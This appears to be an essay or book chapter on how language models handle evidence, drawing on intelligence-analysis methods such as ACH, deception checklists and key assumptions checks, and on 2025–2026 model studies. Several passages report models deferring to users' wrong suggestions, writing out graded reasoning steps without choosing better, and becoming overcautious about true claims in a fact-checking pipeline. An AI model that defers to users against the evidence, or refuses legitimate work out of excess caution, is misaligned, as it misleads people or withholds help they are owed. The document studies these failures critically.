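Some models can choose informative experiments when they have a list of hypotheses and regular updates on how well each one fits. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) had ten models investigate 200 simulated chemical reactions, each of which followed one of twenty known mechanisms. In each of five rounds, the model chose the starting concentrations for an experiment, and software reported how well each mechanism fitted all the results so far. The score was how often the true mechanism fitted best at the end. Because the software weighed the evidence, this score measures how well a model seeks evidence, not how well it draws conclusions from it.

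Kuroki and colleagues compared the models with two simple methods. One spread its five experiments evenly over the possible conditions, and the other used a standard optimisation program to choose each experiment based on the earlier results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 beat both methods. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as the evenly spread experiments, and the other five models did worse. A program that could simulate all the mechanisms in advance did best.

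This looks much better than the small advantage over chance in the gene experiments. The twenty candidates and their scores, which the models in the gene experiments didn't have, probably helped a lot. But the two studies used different models and very different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Two model judges also scored the reasoning behind 1,200 of the proposals, giving 0 to 2 for each of four steps: updating the list of plausible mechanisms, saying how those mechanisms differ, designing an experiment that targets the difference, and predicting what each mechanism would do in it. Nearly all the models updated the list well, and most could describe the differences, but the weaker ones did worse than the others on design and prediction. In one case, two models had identified the same candidate mechanisms. One proposed limiting the reaction's starting material, because a mechanism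 that needs an extra molecule of it should slow down while two others should continue. The other proposed adding some of the product, which had little to do with the main difference between the mechanisms, and made only vague predictions.

Models that scored higher on design and prediction also tended to find the true mechanism more often. The rank correlations were 0.92 for design and 0.74 for prediction, though both are rough because they come from only ten models. Two researchers with chemistry expertise also marked sixty of the proposals. Both largely agreed with the judges about which models predicted well, but only one clearly agreed with them about design.

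Kuroki and colleagues then told nine of the models to go through the four steps explicitly. All nine got higher marks for prediction. The rate at which they found the true mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and each change could have been due to chance. A model can evidently learn to write out the step that good reasoners write out, yet still not choose better experiments. Anyone who marks a model's steps should check that the marks still correlate with accuracy after the model has seen the marking scheme.

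### Does it matter what the model reads first?

Evidence in real cases arrives over time, and a model may settle on an answer too early. Salimi and colleagues tested this by asking eight models to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks in each of 50 cases. In each case, the model received 15 to 25 items of evidence over four to six turns and named a suspect after each turn. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 trials, the model named the same group every time. By my count, the first guess was wrong in about 326 trials, and the model ended up with the right answer in only seven of them.

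Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on an explanation formed from the first evidence. They may be right, but their experiment doesn't establish it. The later evidence may not have been good enough to identify the group, since even the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, was right only 44 per cent of the time at the end. The researchers had also turned off the models' extended reasoning or set it to a minimum. To check for anchoring, researchers could present the same evidence in a different order and see whether the answer changes.

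Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models that could search a small collection of documents. They invented all the facts so that the models could not rely on memory. A typical question was who directed the fictional Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of search results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one irrelevant document. They varied only which of the two supporting documents came first.

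Xiao and Yu ran a separate experiment on confirmation bias. The user either asked a plain question or added a wrong suggestion, such as "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" They recorded whether the model's searches turned up evidence against the suggestion, whether the model opened that evidence, and what it answered.

| Model | Extra wrong answers when the wrong document came first (points) | Gave no definite answer in the order test | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion (points) | Where most of that loss arose |
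|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 15.2 | After opening the evidence |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | None detected | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | None detected | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | None detected | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Uncertain | 27% | No reliable result | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 43.5 | Searching |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 42.0 | Searching |
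| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 34.0 | Choosing what to open |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 21.2 | After opening the evidence |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 21.5 | After opening the evidence |

Order mattered for nine of the ten models, by between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. For the tenth, Fable 5, too many responses were missing to tell which way the effect went. GLM-5 showed the smallest effect, but this is less impressive than it looks because the model declined to choose an answer in 89 per cent of trials, which Xiao and Yu counted as not choosing the wrong one.

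When Xiao and Yu instead gave the models all the evidence at once, they detected no effect of order in nine of the ten. Qwen3-Next was the exception, at 7.5 points. They don't conclude that searching makes models prone to anchoring, because searching wasn't the only difference between the two versions. In the search version, a model had three actions, so searching once and opening both relevant documents used them all and left it with one source on each side. When it received everything, it had all five relevant documents, and in the Stellenbrook example three supported the right answer and two the wrong one. Order may have swayed the models mainly when the evidence was tied. The best response to a tie is to report one, as Haiku 4.5 did in the Stellenbrook example, but the grading gave no credit for that. A fairer comparison would show models without search tools the same two conflicting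 documents.

The traces show whether a model failed to find evidence or failed to use it. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 chose the wrong answer only if it hadn't opened the document supporting the right one. It left that document unopened in most trials. MiniMax M2.5 nearly always opened the right document but still chose the wrong answer 66 per cent of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly, choosing the wrong answer 69 per cent of the time.

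GPT-5.6 Sol behaved quite differently after a user's wrong suggestion. Its searches turned up evidence against the suggestion 41 points less often, and Luna's did so 55.5 points less often, but once Sol had opened such evidence, it never followed the suggestion. Sol therefore failed to use evidence in one experiment and failed to find it in the other, which is a reason not to describe a model as simply "good at using evidence". Part of the search failure may be mechanical, because a keyword search that includes the suggested name will mostly return documents containing that name, whatever the purpose of the search. Following a user's suggestion may also reflect deference to the user as much as confirmation bias.

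A record of unproductive searches can also make models less likely to switch to a better line of search. Xiao and Yu gave nine of the models a record of either ten unproductive searches or ten irrelevant ones, matched for length. Qwen3-Next switched to a more productive line of search in only 23.5 per cent of trials after the unproductive searches, against 87 per cent after the irrelevant ones. Seven other models were also less likely to switch, but by no more than about 17 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 was unaffected. Describing the earlier work as the model's own or as somebody else's made no detectable difference.

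Heuer's core advice is to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis. Giving models this instruction made some more accurate and one less accurate. After a wrong suggestion, it raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23 points, and the model opened opposing evidence about 23 points more often. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more opposing evidence, so the instruction seems to have changed how it used documents it was already reading. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence 7 points more often but became 10.5 points less accurate.

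## How do models handle sources that contradict each other or deceive?

Looking for evidence against a favoured answer helps only if the searcher can judge the evidence found. A report that contradicts all the others may be the only accurate one, or it may be out of date, mistaken or planted by an adversary. Researchers now test models by mixing false documents with true ones. But unless a test also includes honest reports that look suspicious, it cannot show whether a model recognises deception or simply treats every report as suspect.

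### Why reports disagree

If one report in the border example says there is a field hospital near the border and another says there is none, the right response depends on why they disagree.

| Cause | How it might arise | What a good analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Two specialists look at the same tents, and one sees a hospital where the other sees a canteen | Reports both readings and says what would settle the matter |
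| Error | A translator confuses "clinic" with "barracks" | Goes back to the original and checks each step between the event and the report |
| Outdated report | Monday's photograph shows no hospital and Thursday's shows one | Dates each observation and asks what changed |
| Repeated copies | Three newspapers mention a hospital, all relying on one blogger | Traces each report to its origin and counts it once |
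| Deliberate deception | The army disguises its hospital as a supply depot | Asks who could have arranged the evidence, and adds a hypothesis in which they did |

People can honestly disagree no matter how thoroughly they check the evidence. The specialists who argued over Iraq's aluminium tubes were looking at the same tubes, and a compromise between their views would have given policymakers no useful information.

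The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion to the CIA manual has analysts assess the source and the information separately, because an excellent source may openly pass on something heard third- or fourth-hand, and a source with a poor record occasionally has critical information. Other people can also introduce errors, so analysts ask who translated a conversation and whether an informant's handler added opinions. The companion manual also warns about circular reporting, in which a report comes back by another route and looks like independent confirmation. Models that search the web face the same problem because websites often copy each other.

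Computer scientists mostly study such conflicts in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program fetches documents and gives them to a model along with the question. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) lists four reasons why fetched documents disagree, none of them deliberate deception: temporal drift, source error, ambiguity and genuine uncertainty. The system estimates how strongly each passage supports each claim, then combines the estimates so that unresolved disagreement increases the stated uncertainty.

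Some standard ways of combining evidence discard conflict between sources. Suppose one source gives an attack a 99 per cent chance and a show of force 1 per cent, while another gives an exercise 99 per cent and a show of force 1 per cent. Dempster's rule, one such method, removes every combination on which the sources conflict and rescales what remains. It therefore treats a show of force as certain, although both sources thought it very unlikely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out this kind of result in 1979. Preserving the conflict avoids this result, but an analyst still can't tell from a high uncertainty score whether to look for a newer report, a common origin or deception by an adversary.

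### What planted evidence does to the arithmetic

In the original border example, the absence of field hospitals outweighed two reports of cancelled leave, and the probability of an attack came to about 22 per cent. That calculation used a 5 per cent chance that the satellite would detect no hospitals if the army were about to attack.

Now suppose that an army planning to attack has a 50 per cent chance of hiding its hospitals, so that the deployment looks like an exercise. If it does hide them, the photographs are as likely to show no hospitals as they would be in a real exercise, which is 90 per cent of the time. The probability of seeing none, given an attack, becomes:

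P(no hospitals | attack) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475

The likelihood ratio in favour of an exercise drops from 18 to 0.9/0.475, or about 1.9. Multiplying the even starting odds by 4/9, 4/9 and 1.9 gives about 0.37 to 1 for an exercise. The probability of an attack rises from about 22 to about 73 per cent, although the photographs are the same. Even a 15 per cent chance that the army is hiding something would make an attack and an exercise equally likely.

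Ordinary error has a weaker effect. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the satellite photographed the wrong place, where it was equally likely to see hospitals or not, the ratio falls to about 5.9 and an exercise is still slightly more likely, at 54 per cent. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that an attacker would hide its hospitals, the ratio falls to about 4.1 and an attack becomes more likely, at 55 per cent. A single figure for a source's "reliability" can't distinguish random mistakes, which can point either way, from deception, in which an adversary chooses where the false evidence points.

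An ACH matrix with two columns, one for an exercise and one for an attack, does not reflect the change. If "inconsistent" means a probability below 0.5, the missing hospitals are inconsistent with an attack at both 0.05 and 0.475. The totals stay at two inconsistencies against an exercise and one against an attack, even though the most important item has lost most of its value as evidence. That score already favoured an attack, but for the wrong reason. An analyst who had sensibly overruled it because of the missing hospitals would find no reason in the table to reconsider.

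The remedy is to split the attack hypothesis in two:

| Hypothesis | Inconsistent items | Probability if half of attackers would hide their hospitals | Probability if one in a hundred would |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 2 | 27% | 75% |
| Attack, hospitals not hidden | 1 | 4% | 21% |
| Attack, hospitals hidden | 0 | 69% | 4% |

The matrix can now represent deception, but its score ranks the deception hypothesis first in both cases, even the one where deception has only a 4 per cent chance of being true. Deception can explain away almost any item of evidence that doesn't fit, so its column tends to have few inconsistencies. Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, described the hypothesis as almost immune to disconfirmation once an analyst assumes it.

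A more specific hypothesis is easier to test against the evidence. An army careful enough to hide its hospitals would probably try to hide the cancelled leave too. If that lowers the chance of seeing each cancellation under the hidden-attack hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.4, the total probability of an attack falls from 73 to 39 per cent. A good analyst therefore asks what this adversary would have had to do to produce all the evidence, including the parts that exposed it.

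### The deception checklists

The 50 per cent in this calculation was an assumption, and nothing in the matrix could have supplied it. Analysts can at least think about it systematically with a set of checklists devised by Randolph Pherson, Heuer's co-author. A popular summary, The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection*, gives the questions under each of the four headings, whose initials spell out MOM, POP, MOSES and EVE:

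- Motive, opportunity and means: What would the adversary gain? Does it have a channel through which to feed the analyst information, and the ability to fabricate it? What would exposure cost, and could the adversary tell whether the trick was working?
- Past opposition practices: Has this adversary deceived before, and does the present case fit the pattern? If not, have circumstances changed enough to explain a new tactic?
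- Manipulability of sources: Does the source have direct access to what it reports? Could the adversary control or mislead it?
- Evaluation of evidence: Can anyone check the critical item? Do independent sources confirm or contradict it, and is anything missing that ought to be there?

The first two lists help the analyst estimate the probability of deception before looking closely at any report. The third narrows down which reports an adversary could have planted. An army that knows when a satellite passes overhead can arrange what the satellite photographs, but it may be unable to control an informant it does not know about. Only the fourth list covers the content of the evidence.

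The checklist's answers are often less diagnostic than they look, because most sources that matter could lie and would gain something by it. The Mind Collection illustrates the method with the film *Interstellar*, in which a stranded astronaut sends false data about a planet so that someone will rescue him. Under the checklist, he has a strong motive to deceive, and nobody can verify his data. But according to the article, much the same is true of the other astronaut whose planet the crew could choose, and his planet turns out to be habitable.

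A lack of visible signs is no reason to drop the deception hypothesis, as with India's nuclear tests. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, a guide that covers ACH, recommends keeping the hypothesis until there is good cause to reject it, but keeping it doesn't mean that deception is likely.

Patient comparison can sometimes expose deception that a checklist would miss. *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes deep underground command posts that the Soviet Union built outside Moscow and disguised as research facilities. A US Air Force group exposed them in the early 1980s by looking for anomalies and changes across ten years of satellite images. Bruce also defines deception to include "true but tailored" information, so a model that checks every sentence for factual errors could still miss a misleading selection of facts.

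People find it hard to discard false evidence even after learning that it is false. Heuer cites an experiment in which people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received made-up scores. After the researchers explained that the scores were fake, people went on believing they were good or bad at the task. In the Second World War, British intelligence tried to expose one of its own double agents so that the Germans would trust the others more, but the Germans kept trusting him. Researchers could test models for the same problem by giving them a report and then a retraction, and comparing their answers with those of models that never saw the report.

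### Experiments with false documents

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) uses factual questions that a model already answers correctly from memory. The model answers them again with accurate documents, with misleading ones, and with a mixture. Yigit-Sert measures how often the documents override the model's original answer and how its confidence changes. Because the model first answered correctly, a switch to the false answer in a document is good evidence that the document misled it.

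The same feature makes this an incomplete test of judgement. A model could resist every false document by ignoring all documents and repeating what it remembers, but an analyst who did that would fail to notice when something had changed. To catch this, the test would also need questions on which the model's memory is wrong and the documents are right, as well as invented cases, in which memory is no help and the model has to judge the sources against each other. Xiao and Yu's search experiments used invented facts, but nothing marked either of the conflicting sources as more trustworthy.

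Another approach is to tell the model that its sources may conflict. *ConflictScore* (2026) compares two instructions for writing a short report from a set of documents. One asks only for a concise report. The other also tells the model to be cautious, hedge where appropriate, think through all the information and acknowledge any conflicting viewpoints.

The longer instruction changes several things at once, so if the report improves, the cause might be the reminder about conflicts or just the request to think everything through. A model can also follow the instruction by hedging every sentence, even where all the documents agree, so the useful measure is whether it hedges more where they conflict. The answer format matters too. For a separate set of questions, *ConflictScore* asks the model to read web documents and reply only with "(A)" or "(B)". That format can show which source the model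 favored, but it doesn't let the model report that the evidence is split.

*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested whether checking sources helps a model tell true claims from false ones. The researchers asked models to write articles based on claims from fact-checking sources. The right response was to write the article if the claim was true and refuse if it was false. Without checking, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, tended to write the article either way. When the researchers added a step that searched the web for evidence about the claim, the number of articles based on false claims fell sharply in every language tested.

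Two details qualify this apparent success. When the search contradicted a claim, the system never passed the request to the model that would have written the article. Much of the improvement therefore came from filtering requests, and is little evidence of how a model weighs conflicting documents it has read. More importantly, the search step made the system much more cautious about true claims. Some of that caution may be reasonable, since a true claim can be hard to corroborate. But on a test with only false claims, all of the extra caution would have looked like better judgement.

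### False clues in cyberattacks

Working out who carried out a cyberattack is a natural test of reasoning about deception because attackers can easily plant evidence. In February 2018, malware disrupted computer systems at the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of it had a technical fingerprint that matched the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that the fingerprint was forged, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

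Before language models, some researchers tried to handle false clues with formal logic. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (Shakarian, Simari and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that stores evidence about the world separately from conclusions about the attacker. An analyst could record, with a probability attached, that malware contained a hint pointing to the fictional country of Mojave without accepting that Mojave had launched the attack. A better argument could defeat any claim about who was responsible. ACH users could borrow this idea by entering "the photographs show no hospitals" in a matrix row instead of "there are no hospitals".

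*Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) directly tests whether language models can recognize false clues. It breaks attribution into smaller tasks, such as matching an attack to a known group or deciding whether two attacks used the same infrastructure. In the false-flag task, the model has to say whether a clue is intentionally misleading, as when an attacker plants strings of text that imitate another group's tools.

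The test scores this task with F1, a standard measure that combines precision (the share of flagged clues that really are false) with recall (the share of false clues that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 can rank a model that flags every clue as false above one that can partly tell false clues from genuine ones. Suppose that half the clues are false. The first model has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.67, even though an analyst would learn nothing from its flags. If the second model catches half of the false clues and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the genuine ones, its flags would help an analyst, but its F1 is only 0.65.

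In a related task, the model explains which evidence matters most, and the explanation is scored with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences it shares with a reference answer. BLEU is a poor way to score this reasoning because two explanations can share most of their words and still reach opposite conclusions, as in "Trust the test results over the news reports" and "Trust the news reports over the test results".

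AI could also make attribution harder if it helps attackers imitate each other. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) is subtitled "the Collapse of TTP-Based Attribution". APTs, or "advanced persistent threats", are skilled and usually state-backed hackers, and TTPs are an attacker's tactics, techniques and procedures. Imitation makes a technique weaker evidence of who carried out an attack. Suppose a technique appears in 80 per cent of one group's attacks and 2 per cent of everyone else's. Seeing it favours that group by 40 to 1. If a quarter of the other attacks imitate the group, the technique will appear in about 21.5 per cent of them, and the ratio drops to less than 4 to 1. A model trained on old reports may still treat the technique as the group's signature.

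Researchers rarely test systems against deliberate deception. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* reviewed 74 studies and found that agentic systems had been tested only in benign conditions. The survey also contrasts two benchmarks that don't involve deception. GPT-4o, long since surpassed by newer models, scored 91 per cent on multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, while thirty human experts averaged 72 per cent. On a benchmark modelled on analysts' real work, from sorting reports to writing one, none of the models described complex attackers to a standard that analysts would accept. Knowing a great deal about hacking groups is evidently not enough to identify one from messy reports, even when nobody has planted false evidence.

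### Can a model be too suspicious?

Warnings about deception can do harm. Barton Whaley, a scholar of deception whose work Heuer summarises, found ten military cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The recipients believed all five sets of plans that were fake and rejected four of the five that were genuine. They were right once in ten cases, whereas believing every plan or rejecting every plan would have made them right five times.

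Ten cases are too few to establish a rate, but the pattern fits Heuer's explanation. People judge a report largely by whether it matches what they expect, and a competent deceiver gives them what they expect. Whaley studied 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968 and found that deception succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts and exploited the target's existing beliefs in 79 per cent of cases. The success rate is probably too high, since historians take more interest in deceptions that worked. If Heuer is right, telling analysts to be more alert could make matters worse, because they would become more suspicious of reports that contradict their expectations.

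Israeli military intelligence made a mistake of this kind in November 1977, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he was willing to visit Jerusalem. It judged that the offer was most likely a cover for attack preparations. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries later made peace.

Excessive suspicion can also last for years. James Angleton, who ran CIA counterintelligence from 1954 to 1974, believed in a vast Soviet deception plan, and his staff suspected that the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko was part of it. The CIA confined Nosenko for about three years and eventually accepted him as genuine. According to Bruce, the experience left senior operations officers so hostile to claims of deception that they resisted later efforts to study it, even well-founded ones.

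A test of models therefore needs honest cases as well as deceptive ones, and some of the honest evidence should be surprising. If every planted report looks odd and every genuine one looks ordinary, a model can do well by rejecting anything unexpected. Researchers should also report how often the model rejects planted evidence and how often it rejects genuine evidence. A warning has improved the model's judgement if the first rate rises by clearly more than the second. If both rise together, the model has mostly become more cautious, which the results on true and false news claims suggest can happen.

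However, a model that is warned about deception should trust even honest evidence somewhat less. In the border example, a model told that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of hiding its hospitals should cut its probability of an exercise from 78 to 27 per cent. If the troops really are on exercise, the model will get the case wrong despite reasoning correctly. The warning should therefore match how often the case files contain planted evidence. If it implies that half of attackers hide their hospitals when only a tenth do, the test will penalise models for relying on the warning.

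## Do models notice missing evidence and unstated assumptions?

A case file can mislead an analyst even if every report in it is true, because the fact that would settle the matter may be missing. People are poor at allowing for such gaps. Heuer describes an experiment in which experienced mechanics estimated how often different faults stop a car from starting. Some received a list that left out several main causes, which then belonged under "other problems". They raised their estimate for that category only about half as much as they should have.

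An analyst who doesn't know whether a satellite photographed the whole border can say so, but can also easily assume that it did. In experiments published in 2025 and 2026, language models often made similar assumptions instead of pointing out what was missing. They did much better in a medical study that told them to ask questions. None of these experiments used a full key assumptions check, so they tested only parts of this skill.

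### The check, step by step

Van Gelder's complaint about the ACH matrix was that it has nowhere to put the assumptions behind a rating. A key assumptions check puts them in a list of their own. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, defines a key assumption as a hypothesis that analysts have accepted as true and that forms the basis of an assessment, often without their being conscious of it. The check has four steps:

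1. The analysts write down their current judgement where everyone can see it.
2. They list everything, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgement to hold.
3. They challenge each item by asking why they believe it and when it might fail.
4. They keep the assumptions on which the judgement really depends, and note what new information would undermine them.

IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check*, which follows a textbook by Sarah Beebe and Randolph Pherson, recommends including outsiders in the group. It also has the group sort the assumptions by how well the evidence supports them.

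Suppose an analyst on the border case writes, "The troops are on exercise and will not attack this month, because satellite photographs show no field hospitals near the border." The file contains the photographs, the two reports of cancelled leave, a history of the army's last two offensives, and a government announcement that the exercise will end on the 30th.

| Assumption | Support in the file | Mark | What follows if it is false |
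|---|---|---|---|
| This army sets up field hospitals before it attacks | It did so before both earlier offensives | Supported | The missing hospitals mean little, and an attack becomes more likely than an exercise |
| The photographs cover the places where hospitals would stand | None | Unsupported | The same |
| No hospital has arrived since the photographs | The photographs are three days old | Doubtful | The judgement is out of date |
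| The exercise will end on the 30th | Only the government's announcement | Doubtful | The troops stay longer, which alone does not make an attack likely |

The conclusion fails if either of the first two assumptions is false. The analyst should check the second one first because nothing supports it. It is also the easiest to miss because the analyst's sentence doesn't mention coverage. The last assumption is doubtful too, but the analyst doesn't need to check it.

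*Key Assumptions Check* uses an example from the October 2002 search for a sniper who was shooting people around Washington. Investigators assumed, among other things, that one man was acting alone and driving a white van, but the killers were two men in a blue car.

### When does seeing nothing mean something?

How far the analyst should lower the estimate depends on how likely the satellite was to see a hospital if there was one. For either hypothesis H:

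P(none seen | H) = 1 − P(hospital there | H) × P(seen | hospital there)

Suppose hospitals have a 95 per cent chance of being near the border before an attack and a 10 per cent chance of being there during an exercise. The table starts from even odds, as before, and combines the photographs with the two leave cancellations.

| Chance of seeing a hospital that is there | P(none seen), exercise | P(none seen), attack | Likelihood ratio, exercise to attack | Probability of an exercise |
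|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 78% |
| 90% | 0.91 | 0.145 | 6.3 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.525 | 1.8 | 26% |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |

In the top row, someone looked in the right places and found nothing, which is evidence of absence. In the bottom row, the evidence is missing because nobody looked. A hurried analyst might write "no field hospitals observed" in both cases, but the probability of an exercise is 78 per cent in the first and 16 per cent in the second.

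Analysts can rarely put an exact figure on the chance of seeing something, but they can ask what affects it. The Defense Intelligence Agency's companion to the CIA manual has them ask what gaps the coverage has, how often the collector gathers images or signals, and whether an intercepted conversation is complete or part of a longer one.

They also need to ask why evidence is missing, because the reason can itself be diagnostic. If this government bars foreign observers before 80 per cent of its attacks but only 20 per cent of its exercises, the lack of any observers' report favours an attack by four to one. If the observers stayed away because of a rail strike, it favours neither. (Deliberate concealment by the army changes the odds again.)

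### Turning the check into a test

A researcher could turn this example into a test by writing three versions of the file. The first includes a note that the satellite photographed both valleys where a hospital could stand. The second has no information about coverage. The third includes a note that the satellite photographed only the northern valley, although a hospital could equally well be in the southern one.

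The model should be fairly confident of an exercise in the first version and should favour an attack in the third. If the file supplies the other numbers, the probability of an exercise should be about 78 per cent in the first version and 26 per cent in the third. The second version has no single correct figure, so the researcher would check whether the model's answer names coverage as an assumption and includes a question about where the satellite was pointing. A model that gives 78 per cent in all three versions has assumed full coverage in each.

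Two precautions would make the result easier to interpret. The researcher should limit the model to perhaps three assumptions, because a model that lists twenty will probably include the planted one by luck. The researcher should also test a version that changes an unimportant detail, such as the end date of the exercise. If the model's answer changes as much for the date as for the missing valley, it is reacting to any change rather than to the missing evidence in particular.

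Tests need to score whether a model states an assumption separately from whether it accounts for that assumption in its reasoning. An analyst can write "we assume full satellite coverage" at the top of a report and then forget about it.

### False premises

The simplest kind of bad assumption is a false premise in the question itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency's manual warns analysts about such questions and gives "Where is the WMD in Iraq?" as an example. An analyst who tries to answer it has already accepted that Iraq has these weapons.

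*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested several widely used models on questions of this kind about health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, were 2 to 11 per cent more accurate than the others but still failed to challenge 26 to 42 per cent of the false presuppositions. Their answers also depended on how strongly the question expressed the assumption. For instance, asking why garlic cures colds assumes that it does more strongly than asking whether it does.

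Smaller models can do far worse. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a model that runs on the user's own device with 110 questions containing false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The model made up answers to 69 per cent of them. Small size can't be the whole explanation, because the comparable Gemma model did so for about 26 per cent and the Llama model for about 13 per cent. The on-device model also had no uniform tendency to answer or refuse. It wrongly refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 ordinary questions, but it could not tell which questions deserved a refusal.

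A model may also accept a false premise even when it has the information to correct it. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) hides false claims inside routine tasks, such as a request to discuss the controversy when OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2019. (It came out in 2023.) According to the paper, routine task requests suppress corrections that a model could otherwise make. This matters for intelligence work, where the request usually comes from an official who wants a report and may have included a false claim in the request.

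These experiments are easier than the border case in one respect, because the model can check a premise about GPT-4 against what it learned in training. The satellite in the border case is invented, so the model learned nothing about where it was pointing. The model has to notice that the conclusion depends on the satellite's coverage and that the file contains no information about it.

### Missing details

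Questions that omit needed information are a closer test of whether a model notices what is missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes these underspecified questions from ambiguous ones, which have more than one meaning. "Is the bank secure?" is ambiguous if the case involves both a river and a lender, and a careful reader can see both meanings in the words. An underspecified question has a clear meaning but leaves out something needed to answer it. For example, a doctor asked for the right dose of a drug needs the patient's weight, but nothing in the question shows that it is missing. A model can assume a typical adult without saying so and answer confidently.

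*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested this on deep research agents, which search for sources and write up what they find. The researchers gave the agents queries with important details missing and did not warn them that anything might be absent. GPT-5.4 mini then sorted the responses, including the agents' visible reasoning, into three groups. In "unaware" responses, the agent answered without recognising the gap. In "assume" responses, it recognised the gap and proceeded on a stated assumption, and in "ask" responses, it asked the user about it instead.

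"Unaware" was the most common result for every agent, even though answers to many of the incomplete queries got worse. Tongyi-DR recognised gaps least often, while DR Tulu-8B and GPT-5.4 with search tools stated assumptions more often than the rest. Agents that noticed a gap usually made an assumption and continued without asking.

Stating the assumption did not reliably improve the answer, and some answers were worse. An agent that writes "assuming you mean the United States" may still have picked the wrong country. Stating the assumption, like keeping an audit trail, makes the mistake visible, but this helps only if the user reads the assumption and knows it is wrong.

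Models sometimes answer wrongly because the question leaves out necessary details. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) used a language model to check the questions in several standard benchmarks, and it classed between 16 per cent and more than half of each benchmark's questions as underspecified. The question in the paper's title, for example, doesn't identify the championship or the year. Models did significantly worse on underspecified questions, and improved when the researchers added the missing details without changing the official answers.

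Benchmarks like these may therefore understate what models know. They may also reward models for guessing what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. If the answer key has only one answer to the question about the richest club, a model scores a point for guessing the right championship but nothing for asking which one is meant.

### Declining to answer, and whether longer reasoning helps

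Other experiments test whether models decline questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested twenty models on twenty datasets covering missing details, false premises, questions with no known answer, matters of opinion and outdated information. A question with missing details might ask how far a train travels between noon and three o'clock without giving its speed.

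The same datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't score well by declining every question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses a sample of 8,220 questions from the benchmark and classes 3,678 of them (about 45 per cent) as unanswerable.

Larger models were little better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Models with extra training in reasoning were 24 per cent worse at it on average than their counterparts without that training, and they were worse even in mathematics and science, where they had practised most. A carefully written instruction made models decline more often, though Kirichenko and colleagues do not think it gave them the ability to reason about uncertainty. The models date from mid-2025 or before, so the exact figures are a poor guide to today's leading models.

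By contrast, reasoning models did slightly better on false presuppositions. The difference may come from what each task requires. To challenge a false claim, a model has to recall the truth and compare it with the question, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. The train problem requires it to stop looking for an answer, but mathematics training usually rewards a correct final answer, which could teach a model to supply a speed for the train. This explanation is plausible, but neither study establishes it. Both compare different models, so neither isolates the effect of letting the same model reason for longer. On this evidence, longer reasoning helps modestly with false statements and may hurt when a question has no answer.

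Models seem to notice more than they report. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but fail to decline when it isn't. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly reports that models recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask about the ambiguity. If this also holds for case files, a test based only on the final judgement will miss some of what the model noticed. The researcher should also ask the model directly what information is missing, in a separate run so that the question doesn't improve the judgement being tested.

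A model can score well for declining to answer and still not give an analyst quite what they need. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* describes a model trained to put "I don't know" in its answer box, where a program can easily find it. An official deciding whether to evacuate a border town can do little with that answer. A useful report on the second version of the border file would give a wide range for the chance of an attack and explain that photographs of the southern valley would narrow it.

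### Guessing at facts

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess when they don't know the answer. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that compares AI systems, tests models on factual questions from fields such as law, health and software in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The test's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

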